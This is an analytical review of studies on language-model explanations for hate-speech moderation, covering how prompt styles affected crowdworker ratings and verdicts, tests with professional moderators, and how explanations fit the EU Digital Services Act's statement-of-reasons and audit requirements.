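The researchers recruited participants living in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk and Clickworker, two sites that pay people for small online tasks. They kept only responses from people who got a simple sum, such as 8 + 3, right. Participants read the tweet and any explanation that came with it, then rated how hateful the tweet was from 1 to 5. They then rated the explanation for fluency, informativeness, persuasiveness and soundness.

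### Which explanations raters preferred

The table gives the average ratings. "Steps" means the step-by-step prompt. Each cell shows the rating for tweets the dataset labels non-hateful, then the rating for tweets it labels hateful.

| Explanation shown | Fluency | Informativeness | Persuasiveness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why: hateful | 3.91 / 3.85 | 3.65 / 3.75 | 3.37 / 3.60 | 3.49 / 3.70 |
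| Why: non-hateful | 3.33 / 3.04 | 3.21 / 2.59 | 3.03 / 2.33 | 3.14 / 2.35 |
| Why: both | 3.92 / 3.90 | 3.39 / 3.38 | 3.20 / 3.19 | 3.20 / 3.35 |
| Steps: hateful | 3.63 / 3.65 | 3.55 / 3.51 | 3.27 / 3.38 | 3.47 / 3.65 |
| Steps: non-hateful | 3.65 / 3.42 | 3.65 / 3.39 | 3.21 / 2.79 | 3.41 / 2.88 |
| Steps: both | 3.60 / 3.49 | 3.51 / 3.35 | 3.21 / 3.02 | 3.41 / 3.26 |
| Context | 3.07 / 2.39 | 2.93 / 1.95 | 2.71 / 1.86 | 3.09 / 2.16 |

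Step-by-step prompts improved explanations arguing that a tweet is non-hateful by about 0.42 points on average. Wang and colleagues conclude that breaking the analysis into steps helps GPT-3 with this harder task. But the gain was 0.54 on tweets the dataset labels hateful and only 0.30 on tweets it labels non-hateful. The steps therefore helped most when GPT-3 was arguing for the wrong label, which is of little use to moderators.

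For hateful tweets, the plain why-question scored about 0.15 points higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that people prefer a short, direct explanation of an offensive tweet. The difference is small, and for soundness it is close to zero (0.02 and 0.05).

On non-hateful tweets, raters found the wrong why-answer, which argued for "hateful", more persuasive than the right one, with average scores of 3.37 and 3.03. The wrong answer also scored higher on the other three qualities. This is partly because some of the non-hateful tweets contain slurs, and it is easier to point to a slur than to explain why the tweet is harmless.

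GPT-3 argued less persuasively for labels that contradicted the dataset's, but only when arguments for the same label are compared across tweets. Its case for "hateful" was more persuasive on hateful tweets (3.60) than on non-hateful ones (3.37). On non-hateful tweets, however, its why-answers for "hateful" were on average more persuasive than those for "non-hateful", so a moderator who chose the more persuasive answer would tend to reach the wrong verdict. With step-by-step prompts, this gap nearly disappeared (3.27 for "hateful" against 3.21 for "non-hateful").

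The context answers scored lowest on every quality, for both kinds of tweet. They averaged 28 words, and many restated the tweet. Their informativeness on hateful tweets was just 1.95, although the prompt's purpose was to supply information.

The fluency scores are a reason to be careful with all these numbers. On hateful tweets, the why-answers scored 3.85 for fluency when they argued for "hateful" and 3.04 when they argued for "non-hateful", though GPT-3's grammar shouldn't depend much on the label. Raters probably marked down the grammar of answers they disliked for other reasons. If so, the scores for the four qualities partly reflect one general impression, and an improvement in all four is weaker evidence than four independent improvements would be.

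### How far the explanations moved people

The next table shows people's average ratings of how hateful the tweets were, and how each average differs from the average without an explanation. One asterisk marks a difference significant at the 5% level, and two mark significance at the 1% level.

| Explanation shown | Non-hateful tweets | Change | Hateful tweets | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | | 3.96 | |
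| Why: hateful | 3.64 | +0.48** | 3.94 | −0.02 |
| Why: non-hateful | 2.73 | −0.43** | 3.57 | −0.39** |
| Why: both | 3.14 | −0.02 | 3.97 | +0.01 |
| Steps: hateful | 3.25 | +0.09 | 4.39 | +0.43** |
| Steps: non-hateful | 2.69 | −0.47** | 3.81 | −0.15 |
| Steps: both | 3.13 | −0.03 | 4.11 | +0.15 |
| Context | 2.82 | −0.34* | 4.05 | +0.09 |

The changes in the last row come from subtracting the averages. Wang and colleagues report −0.24 and +0.11 instead, a mismatch that appears in both the preprint and the published version. The direction of the changes is the same either way, but the error could be in the averages or in the differences, so anyone citing the context result should check it against the raw data.

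In five of eight cases, one-sided explanations moved the average rating by 0.4 to 0.5 points towards the label they argued for. The short argument for "hateful" made non-hateful tweets seem more hateful, and the short argument for "non-hateful" made every kind of tweet seem less hateful.

Wang and colleagues' explanations don fully fit the results. They suggest that the short case for "hateful" had no effect on hateful tweets because people already considered those tweets hateful. But the step-by-step case raised ratings of the same tweets from 3.96 to 4.39, so their ratings could still rise. They also suggest that the step-by-step case for "non-hateful" didn't change opinions of hateful tweets because its reasoning was convoluted and unsound. But raters found it sounder than the short version (2.88 against 2.35), which had a larger effect.

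The persuasiveness ratings were just as misleading. On hateful tweets, the short case for "non-hateful" scored only 2.33 for persuasiveness but lowered the hatefulness ratings by 0.39. The step-by-step case scored higher, at 2.79, but lowered them by only 0.15, which was not significant. People are apparently poor judges of what has persuaded them, or at least of what persuades people in general. To find out whether an explanation sways its moderators, a platform should compare their verdicts with and without it rather than ask them how convincing it was.

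The context prompt's quality scores show that raters liked it least, but in the table it did at least as well as any other prompt at helping them tell hateful tweets from non-hateful ones. A useful explanation should increase the gap between the ratings of the two kinds of tweet. Without an explanation the gap was 0.80 points. The short case for "hateful" reduced it to 0.30, while the context answers increased it to 1.23, or 1.15 if the printed changes are right. The one-sided step-by-step answers were close behind, at 1.14 and 1.12. These gaps are rough because there were so few ratings.

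All the changes in the table are measured against the same baseline, the ratings of the 300 people who saw no explanation. If those people happened to be a little stricter than the rest, every explanation would seem to make tweets look less hateful. A chance difference like this couldn't explain effects in both directions, but it could easily account for the smaller ones.

### What counts as a misclassification

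Wang and colleagues also converted the ratings into labels. A rating of 1 or 2 counted as "non-hateful", a rating of 4 or 5 counted as "hateful", and the majority of the three raters decided the final label. By this measure, explanations caused people to misclassify about 20% of the tweets.

Here, "misclassify" means to give a different verdict from the group that saw no explanation. That group was not a reliable standard. Its average for the non-hateful tweets was 3.16, slightly on the hateful side of the midpoint, so it must have disagreed with the dataset's labels on many of them. If an explanation led people to call one of those tweets non-hateful, the researchers counted a misclassification even though the new verdict agreed with the dataset.

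This may have happened with the context answers. Wang and colleagues report that people who read them changed a significant number of verdicts from hateful to non-hateful. But the average rating fell only for tweets labeled non-hateful in the dataset, so some of these changes were probably corrections.

A second problem is that ratings can differ by chance. Each tweet was rated by three people with an explanation and by three different people without one, and two groups can disagree about the same tweet simply because they contain different people. The researchers didn't repeat the condition without explanations, which would have shown how often this happens.

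A rough calculation gives an idea. Suppose each rater calls a tweet hateful with probability $q$, and ignore ratings of 3. The probability that a group of three has a hateful majority is

$$m = 3q^2 - 2q^3$$

and the probability that two separate groups reach different verdicts is $2m(1-m)$. If raters tend to split two to one on a tweet, two groups will disagree 38% of the time. If they tend to split 95 to 5, the figure is 1.4%. Half the tweets in the study had divided the original annotators two to one. If the new raters split the same way on those 50 tweets, and 95 to 5 on the rest, then about 20 verdicts in 100 would change with no explanation at all.

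That happens to match the reported figure, but the assumptions are only plausible guesses, and the true share could be well above or below 20%. Such disagreement is common even among experts. When Liartis and colleagues had three people who work on hate speech label each tweet, at least one said "yes" and another "no" on 29% of the English tweets. The shifts in the average ratings are still good evidence that one-sided explanations influence people, but the 20% figure shouldn't be quoted as the share of decisions that those explanations spoil.

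### Ratings for one tweet

The "maybe ban the nazis" tweet, which the dataset labels non-hateful, shows that a small change can alter a verdict. The table gives the average quality ratings and all three hatefulness ratings.

| Explanation shown | Fluency | Informativeness | Persuasiveness | Soundness | Hatefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | | 2, 2, 4 |
| Why: hateful | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4, 1, 4 |
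| Why: non-hateful | 4.0 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2, 1, 1 |
| Steps: hateful | 3.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3, 4, 1 |
| Steps: non-hateful | 4.0 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Context | 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3, 4, 3 |

Most raters who saw no explanation judged the tweet non-hateful, while most who saw the short argument for "hateful" judged it hateful. That argument had the lowest persuasiveness score in the table. One rater in the first group thought the tweet hateful, and one in the second group gave it the lowest possible rating. Replacing one participant in either group could have kept the majority verdict the same.

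The step-by-step argument that the tweet was hateful produced one vote each way and a 3, so the majority rule gives no verdict. The context answer produced a 4 and two 3s. Its average of 3.33 was the highest for this tweet, although the context prompt never mentioned hatefulness.

This tweet is not typical of the study. Its context answer scored far above the average for context answers, and its why-answer for "non-hateful" was rated twice as persuasive as the one for "hateful". On average, though, why-answers for "hateful" scored higher on most measures even when the tweet was non-hateful. A reader who saw only this example would overestimate both the context questions and the raters.

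### Two-sided explanations

Showing both arguments together almost cancelled their effect on the average. Two-sided why-answers changed the average by 0.02 points or less, while two-sided step-by-step answers changed it by 0.03 for non-hateful tweets and 0.15 for hateful ones. Wang and colleagues recommend the two-sided format for moderators.

Yet people who saw the two-sided why-answers changed a significant number of verdicts. If the average stays the same, these changes must roughly balance out. Perhaps each argument convinced different readers, though chance would also produce this pattern.

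The two-sided step-by-step answers led to fewer changed verdicts, but they averaged 173 words, compared with 75 for the two-sided why-answers. Some step-by-step answers didn't fit on a phone screen, and 69 of the 300 people in this condition didn't scroll down to read the rest. The case for "hateful" came first, so these people may have seen only that side.

Excluding the 69 ratings further reduced the number of changed verdicts. This fits the idea that two-sided explanations work when people read both sides, but it doesn't prove it, because people who scroll to the end may simply be more careful. The exclusion also left an average of 2.3 ratings per tweet, so some majority verdicts depended on two people, who could tie.

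A more recent experiment, reported in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), had a clearer standard for judging errors. It asked 450 people to report illegal posts, as users can under the European Union's Digital Services Act, and to choose which provision of German criminal law each post violated. Some participants saw a single suggestion with a short rationale, some saw arguments for and against several provisions, and the rest had no help. The researchers deliberately made one of the two suggestions wrong so they could tell when the AI had misled someone.

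When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments on all sides chose the correct legal provision more often than those who saw a single suggestion, but the single suggestion led to faster decisions when the AI was right. This supports Wang and colleagues' recommendation only indirectly, because participants were choosing between laws that an illegal post might have broken, while a moderator often has to decide whether a post is harmful at all.

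### How large a better test would be

The effects that matter in Wang and colleagues' study are around 0.4 points. To plan a study that would detect such a difference between two conditions, researchers need to know how much individual ratings vary. As a rough guide, the standard deviation in Liartis and colleagues' six sets of ratings for the content of an explanation ranged from 0.67 to 1.43, with an average close to 1.1. Ratings of hatefulness may vary more.

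With a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1.1, a difference $\delta$ of 0.4, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of independent ratings in each condition is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 1.21}{0.16} \approx 119$$

Ratings of the same tweet are not independent, because people tend to agree about a tweet that is obviously hateful. If three people rate each tweet and their ratings have a correlation of 0.3, the requirement grows by a factor of

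$$1 + (3 - 1) \times 0.3 = 1.6$$

which gives about 190 ratings, or 64 tweets. Using the same tweets in both conditions would lower this number, since part of the variation between tweets would cancel out. A larger standard deviation would raise it. At 1.43, the study would need about 200 independent ratings or 320 correlated ones.

Wang and colleagues collected 150 ratings on 50 tweets for each label in each condition. This falls between the 119 and 190 ratings needed to detect the study's largest effects, so it was about the right size for those but much too small for the rest. Detecting a change of 0.15, the effect of two-sided step-by-step answers on hateful tweets, would take about 845 independent ratings per condition, or 1,350 with three per tweet. The finding of "no significant change" therefore does not rule out a small effect from two-sided explanations.

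These figures are for one comparison on one kind of tweet, so a better study would need that many ratings for hateful tweets and the same number again for non-hateful ones. It would also need a second group that sees no explanation, so that the researchers could subtract the verdicts that change by chance. Collecting one rating each for more tweets would be more efficient than collecting more ratings of the same tweets, but the researchers could then no longer take a majority verdict on each tweet.

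### Step-by-step prompts in newer models

Several newer studies cover parts of the comparison, but none repeats all of it. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on hateful memes with and without step-by-step prompts. The models chose their own labels, unlike GPT-3 in 2023. Seven of the nine classified the memes better when they wrote steps, and average macro-F1 rose by 0.022.

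However, all nine models' explanations became less similar to the reference explanations, falling by an average of about 6 points out of 100 on BERTScore, which compares texts by the meaning of their words. Kmainasi and colleagues describe this as a loss of explanation quality, but the references are short texts that GPT-4o wrote and people checked, so a longer explanation would score lower even if it were better. Wang and colleagues' human ratings are better evidence of explanation quality, even though they are for an older model.

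*From XAI to Stories* also seems to be evidence against asking for step-by-step reasoning. The study, by Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), compared eight ways of prompting models to explain forecasts of a household's electricity use, with GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 as judges. A plain request scored 4.35 out of 5, and a request for step-by-step reasoning scored 4.17, or 4.01 with demonstrations. The researchers conclude that chain-of-thought prompting makes the explanations worse.

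The comparison isn't fair, though, because three models answered the plain request and only two answered the step-by-step prompts. The researchers left out DeepSeek-R1 because it reasons by default. It also gave the best explanations, averaging 4.66 against 4.29 for GPT-4o and 3.90 for Llama-3. Leaving it out would lower the average by about 0.19 points, which is the entire gap between the plain request and the step-by-step one. There is firmer evidence that the best prompt depended strongly on the model, and that the choice of model mattered more than the choice of prompt.

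Models also differ widely when they explain hate speech. Hu and Lee tested seven models on HateXplain with two solved examples in the prompt, and the average HateXScores ranged from 0.48 (Llama 8B) to 0.89 (GPT-4o). Wang and colleagues tested one model with four solved examples, so a different model or different examples might have changed their ranking of the three prompts.

The choice of model may matter most for benign posts. Nghiem and colleagues had 14 crowdworkers compare explanations by Llama and the older, smaller T5, both arguing for the correct label. They had no clear preference for hateful or offensive posts, but overwhelmingly preferred Llama's explanations for normal posts. Similarly, GPT-3's explanations in 2023 varied more with the prompt for "non-hateful" than for "hateful". Any competent model can explain why a slur is offensive, so a test that uses only hateful posts may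 miss most of the difference between two models or prompts.

### Adding background to a why-answer

GPT-3's context answers did poorly partly because they contained so little of it. In *PEACE 2.0*, Damo, Petiot and colleagues (2026) had small open models explain why messages were hateful, with and without background from a library of 32,792 documents, mostly United Nations and European Union texts on law and human rights. To provide the background, the software looked up relevant passages, and the model summarised them before writing its explanation.

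Three trained annotators rated the results on the four qualities that Wang and colleagues used and on how specific the explanation was to the message. The table gives the average ratings.

| Quality | Explicit hate: no background | With background | Implicit hate: no background | With background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Informativeness | 2.84 | 4.38 | 2.72 | 4.64 |
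| Persuasiveness | 3.52 | 4.68 | 3.86 | 4.72 |
| Soundness | 4.56 | 4.88 | 4.58 | 4.80 |
| Specificity | 3.78 | 4.86 | 4.40 | 4.88 |

Every explanation got full marks for fluency. Newer models write better than GPT-3, but the trained annotators also seem to have judged grammar separately from their opinion of the argument, which the crowdworkers in 2023 apparently did not. The large gains in informativeness suggest that adding background to a why-answer works better than replacing the answer with background.

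The gains in persuasiveness are less clearly beneficial. The test included only hateful messages, so the explanations supported the right label. If background makes explanations equally convincing when a non-hateful message is wrongly flagged, it will mislead more moderators. Damo and colleagues also defined persuasiveness as convincing the person who wrote the message and creating empathy in bystanders, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2023.

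### Explanations of wrong verdicts

Liartis and colleagues' *Explain the Flag* comes closest to testing what happens when a newer system explains its own mistakes. The system combines two methods. The first searches a text for terms from a dictionary of derogatory language (3,904 entries in English, 1,644 in French and 288 in Greek), then has a language model decide whether the writer used the term hatefully. The second uses no list of terms and has the model look for attacks on a group. If both methods flag the text, the model merges their explanations into one.

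The 18 raters had also helped label the 1,600 test texts. The table gives their average scores for the explanations, with standard deviations in brackets, and the share of flagged texts that a majority of annotators considered hateful.

| Language | Model | Content | Fluency | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 4.24 (1.27) | 4.66 (0.70) | 92% |
| English | Llama-based | 3.92 (1.43) | 4.59 (0.71) | 82% |
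| French | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 4.45 (0.67) | 4.65 (0.61) | 96% |
| French | Llama-based | 4.40 (0.76) | 4.66 (0.59) | 92% |
| Greek | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3.35 (1.13) | 4.12 (0.60) | 75% |
| Greek | Llama-based | 3.19 (1.14) | 4.04 (0.65) | 82% |

Content scores varied far more than fluency scores, partly because explanations of wrong verdicts stayed fluent. Liartis and colleagues attribute much of the drop in Greek to false alarms, but these can't explain all of it. The Llama-based models were right equally often in English and Greek, yet their content score was 0.73 points lower in Greek. A different model was used for each language, and the Greek one may have explained less well.

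Raters who gave an explanation a low score could say what was wrong with it. For Claude in English, 53% of the complaints were about irrelevant information and 24% about wordiness. In French, 76% were about wordiness. Incorrect details made up less than 2% of the complaints for every model and language. An explanation that wrongly calls a text hate speech may therefore contain no factual error for a moderator to catch, because its statements about the text can be true without justifying the verdict.

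The researchers didn't compare prompting methods systematically, but they changed their prompts after reading early output. At first, the dictionary method flagged almost every use of a listed term, even innocent ones. They then had the model identify the term's meaning, consider both a hateful and a neutral reading, and then decide. This seemed to reduce the errors. The revised prompt is based on two-sided explanations, but the model weighs the two readings before it gives a verdict, so the moderator gets the benefit without having to read 173 words.

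## Presenting explanations to moderators and users

Besides wording the prompt, a platform has to decide who sees the explanation, in what form and when. A moderator has to reach a correct verdict in a few seconds, a user whose post has disappeared wants to know why, and an auditor wants to check how the platform decides. Few studies have tested explanations on professional moderators, so much of the evidence comes from controlled experiments on other decisions, such as judging the price of a used car.

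### A survey of AI researchers

In *Is Explanation All You Need?*, Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues (2024) surveyed 15 AI researchers before and after showing them explanations of abusive language. The participants first rated how useful and trustworthy a system would be if it explained its classifications instead of only giving them. They then spent up to an hour on 70 texts from HateXplain and Latent Hatred, with explanations from four open models, and answered the same questions again.

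Usefulness ratings fell by an average of 48% and trustworthiness ratings by 64%. The exact percentages mean little with so few people, but both ratings clearly fell. The most common usefulness rating dropped from the highest of five to the second lowest.

Four participants said the error they had seen most was faulty logic, such as contradictions, and three said it was vagueness. Cultural bias, invented facts and irrelevant information got two votes each. Many of the errors involved sarcasm or self-deprecating humour.

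Eleven of the 15 wanted explanations that fit human reasoning, and only three wanted ones that fit the model's. One hoped an explanation would "guide my own reasoning", which is risky if the explanation supports the wrong label.

The models were small and are now badly outdated. The reference explanations were also weak, and participants rejected 39% of them. For benign texts, the references stated only that the text contained no abusive content. The survey is good evidence that poor explanations disappoint people who expected a lot, but it can't show how those people would rate a current model.

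### Structured explanations for professional moderators

*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves et al., 2024) tested explanations on 25 experienced Snapchat moderators. Each judged 2,400 posts from a public dataset, 800 in each of three settings. In one, they saw only the post. In another, they also saw the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, which the researchers call a generic explanation. In the third, they saw a structured explanation, made of coloured tags on the post. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, the tags mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

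The explanations came from human annotators because the best model available for the task had an F1 of only 53%. To imitate a fallible model, the researchers gave 10% of the posts a wrong explanation and included another 10% that broke no rule. The order of the settings varied between moderators.

| | Policy rule | Tags |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in time per post | +0.02 s | −1.34 s |
| Moderators who became faster | 20% | 36% |
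| No significant change | 52% | 52% |
| Moderators who became slower | 28% | 12% |
| Used the explanations consistently | 8% | 60% |
| Looked at them only when in doubt | 80% | 32% |
| Ignored them | 12% | 8% |

Moderators took 18.14 seconds per post on average, so the tags saved 7.4% of their time, or about 18 minutes in four hours. The three moderators who were slower with tags had all worked with tags first, while they were still getting used to unfamiliar posts. The saving could grow with practice.

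Accuracy didn't change significantly in either setting, even on the harmless posts and those with wrong explanations. This is reassuring because one-sided explanations shifted crowdworkers' ratings in the 2023 comparison. Professional moderators know their policy well, which may make them harder to mislead. But four in five posts came with a correct explanation, and moderators might lose time, or trust in the tags, if a model made more mistakes.

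The study didn't test free text from a language model. A model prompted for the target, the quoted words and the type of attack could supply similar tags, which software could then place on the post.

### What people like and what helps them decide

The tags were fast, and 84% of the moderators preferred them. Preference is generally a poor guide to whether explanations are useful, though, because many studies of explanations don't test whether they help people make better decisions.

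In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) had 166 people compare two explanations of why a system had marked product reviews as fake or genuine. One was a written list of reasons from a language model, such as contradictory stories about who the gift was for. The other highlighted the words that had influenced a classifier. Participants rated the pair from −2 (highlighting much better) to 2 (written list much better).

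Written explanations were rated better on all six scales. Their average advantage was 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.31 for understandability and 1.20 for help with deciding, and the smallest was 0.83, for mental effort. However, the researchers didn't measure whether anyone got better at spotting fake reviews. Ratings of satisfaction, trust, understandability and help with deciding correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher, so they probably reflect one general impression. The prompt had asked for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation", and participants may simply have rewarded the model for following it.

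Naveed and colleagues expect highlighting to work better where particular words indicate the answer, such as in hate speech. That is plausible for slurs but not for implicit hate. Some participants found the written reasons too long and asked for short ones with highlights, similar to what the Snapchat moderators had.

Written explanations look less useful in experiments that do measure decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026), 320 people predicted somebody's income bracket or whether a student would pass a class. Everybody saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three quarters also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Accuracy was about the same in all groups. People who saw neutral explanations followed the predictions more often than people who saw none, and much of the increase came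 from cases where GPT-4o was wrong.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, seem to contradict this, since explanations did improve accuracy when 240 people judged the prices of used cars. But the AI was right 75% of the time, so people could do better just by following it more often. Suppose that a model's yes-or-no verdicts are right with probability $p$, and that people follow right verdicts with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$. Their accuracy is

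$$A = p\,a + (1-p)(1-b)$$

If an explanation makes moderators follow the model more often by the same amount $\Delta$ when it is right ($a$) and when it is wrong ($b$), their accuracy changes by $(2p-1)\Delta$, where $p$ is the model's accuracy. With $p = 0.75$, following the model 10 percentage points more often raises moderators' accuracy by 5 points, even though they are no better at spotting its errors. On difficult posts where the model is wrong more often than right, the same explanation would make moderators less accurate.

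Testing explanations on easy posts can give a platform misleadingly good results, because misplaced trust hardly shows when a model is nearly always right (*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, 2026). Agreement between moderators doesn't show that their decisions are accurate either. In *Prompting in the Dark* (2025), a study of text labelling, people who saw a model's explanations agreed more with its labels, and therefore with each other.

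### Choosing what a moderator sees

A label saves moderators time on easy posts, but evidence may help them more on hard ones. *ComplLLM* (2026) tested this on 232 people who judged whether conversations with chatbots were toxic. Everyone saw a recommendation, which was the verdict of one demographic group of annotators. The correct answer was the majority verdict of all annotators.

Participants were right 49.8% of the time with the recommendation alone and 48.2% when they also saw a strong model's prediction. With short written signals from a model trained to find what the recommendation missed, they were right 60.9% of the time. Accuracy was 48.0% with signals from another method, so the choice of evidence mattered more than the format. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a platform hides the recommendation, because participants could always see it.

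Platforms should take particular care when showing labels from several checks. Mishra and colleagues' system judged each car from its photographs and its specifications. When participants could see that the two judgements agreed, they followed the advice more, even though it was no more likely to be right. Seeing the judgements disagree didn't change their decisions. A note that "both checks flagged this post" could sway moderators in the same way, so a platform should find out whether such agreement predicts correct verdicts before showing it.

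Asking moderators for their own verdict before showing them the model's gives them a view to compare with it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyses 206 cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of the person's confidence, on a five-point scale, reduced the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 42%. Someone with an even chance of switching would have a 37% chance if they were one point more confident. This reluctance to switch protects confident mistakes as well as good judgements.

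The extra step also takes time. Mishra and colleagues describe earlier research on "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept advice and reduces overreliance but takes more effort. Just showing the explanation a piece at a time may achieve less. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), a language model's analyses made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance when people predicted incomes and reoffending, whether the analyses appeared together or one at a time.

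**One-sided and two-sided explanations.** Explanations that argue for both answers seem most useful when the model is wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found in *Confirmation bias* that they improved people's accuracy in those cases but not overall. This fits the experiment on reporting illegal posts. Since moderators don't know in advance which verdicts are wrong, a platform could reserve two-sided explanations for posts where the model's verdict varies between runs.

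Long explanations give moderators more to check, but they take longer to read, and some participants in a 2023 study never scrolled to the end. Fields are quicker to use than free text, as the Snapchat experiment suggests, but they are less suitable for implicit hate, which may contain no words to tag. A sentence stating the implied meaning would fill that gap. No study has compared tags with such sentences among professional moderators.

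The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) proposes automating easy cases and giving human experts written reasons in hard ones. For posts that reach a moderator, the evidence favours showing tags and a rule number by default. When the verdict is uncertain, the moderator could decide first and then read one or two sentences arguing for each side.

### Telling users why their post disappeared

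Users often don't understand why a platform has removed their post. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) cites a survey of 907 Reddit users whose posts had been removed, in which 37% did not understand why and only 18% considered the removal appropriate. It also cites evidence that explanations help guide users' later behaviour, with no significant difference between explanations from human moderators and bots.

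Giving users specific reasons for a moderation decision seems to work better than linking to the rules. According to research summarised in *Who, Why, and How* (2026), sending users to generic guidelines makes moderation seem less fair, while transparent explanations increase trust. Users who get an explanation may also keep posting, but it is unclear whether they have accepted the rules or learned to get around them, since a specific explanation can teach them to do either.

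Explanations for removed posts need a different format from explanations for posts under review. The decision is final unless the user appeals, so the explanation should give the verdict, the rule and the words that broke it. Including an argument that the post was harmless would only confuse the user about why it was removed.

### What Article 17 requires

In the European Union, such explanations are a legal duty. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, requires hosting services to send a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when they remove or demote a post, cut off payments, or suspend an account because of illegal content or a breach of their terms. There are a few exceptions, such as deceptive bulk advertising. The statement must contain at least:

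- the restriction and, where relevant, its duration and territory;
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision, including, where relevant, whether it followed a user's report;
- any use of automated means to find the post or make the decision;
- the law or contractual term that the platform relied on, and why the post falls under it;
- the ways to challenge the decision.

For a post that says "immigrants are parasites", a statement could read: "We have permanently removed your post in all countries. It calls immigrants 'parasites', which breaks rule 4 of our terms, the ban on comparing protected groups to animals. Another user reported the post, and a moderator made the decision without automated tools. You can complain to us free of charge within six months, or go to an out-of-court body or a court."

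A language model could draft the second sentence. The rest should come from the platform's records, since a model given only the post would have to invent it.

The law asks for what the platform relied on, so a persuasive argument that played no part in the decision isn't enough. On a plain reading of the article, the prompts differ in how much they can contribute:

| Output | Use in a statement of reasons |
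|---|---|
| Why-answer for an assigned label | A draft, if whoever made the decision confirms that it gives the actual grounds |
| Self-explanation | A draft when the model made the decision, but it may omit what influenced the model |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Too long, and may include arguments that the model rejected |
| Context answer | Unsuitable as the reason, because it names no rule and may contain guesses |
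| Two-sided explanation | Unsuitable, because half of it argues against the decision |
| Verdict with rule number and quoted words | The closest fit, once somebody has checked it and added the other facts |

It is less clear how specific the explanation has to be. Article 17 requires it to be as precise as "reasonably possible" and to enable the user to appeal effectively. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) notes that there is no benchmark for this, and that most statements in the European Commission's public database only cite a breach of the platform's terms. A model could easily write a more specific reason, but a detailed reason that is wrong would be worse for an appeal than a vague one.

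The law can also require explanations of benign verdicts. Article 17 doesn't require a statement of reasons when a platform leaves up a reported post. But the person who reported it can complain, and Article 20 requires all but the smallest online platforms to answer complaints with a "reasoned decision". Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, which can't be made solely by automated means. A model could still draft the answer or set out both sides for the human reviewer.

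### What to keep for an auditor

*Record Sufficiency* (2026) describes the statement of reasons as the most developed record that the law prescribes for individual decisions. But the statement contains too little for an auditor to learn how explanations affect moderation. It doesn't include the prompt, so an auditor couldn't tell whether the model chose the label or only argued for it.

A platform should store the post and the context that the moderator saw, the policy in force, the exact prompt, the model version, the unedited output and any reasoning the model provides. It should also keep step-by-step and two-sided answers that are unsuitable for users, so that an auditor can test them as evidence.

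The moderator's verdicts before and after seeing the explanation are just as valuable. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calculates how often people who first disagreed with the AI switched to its answer, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. An auditor could do the same with a sample of posts that independent experts have judged without seeing any explanation. If moderators switched 60% of the time when the model was right and 55% of the time when it was wrong, they would be following its explanations almost regardless of whether its verdict was correct.
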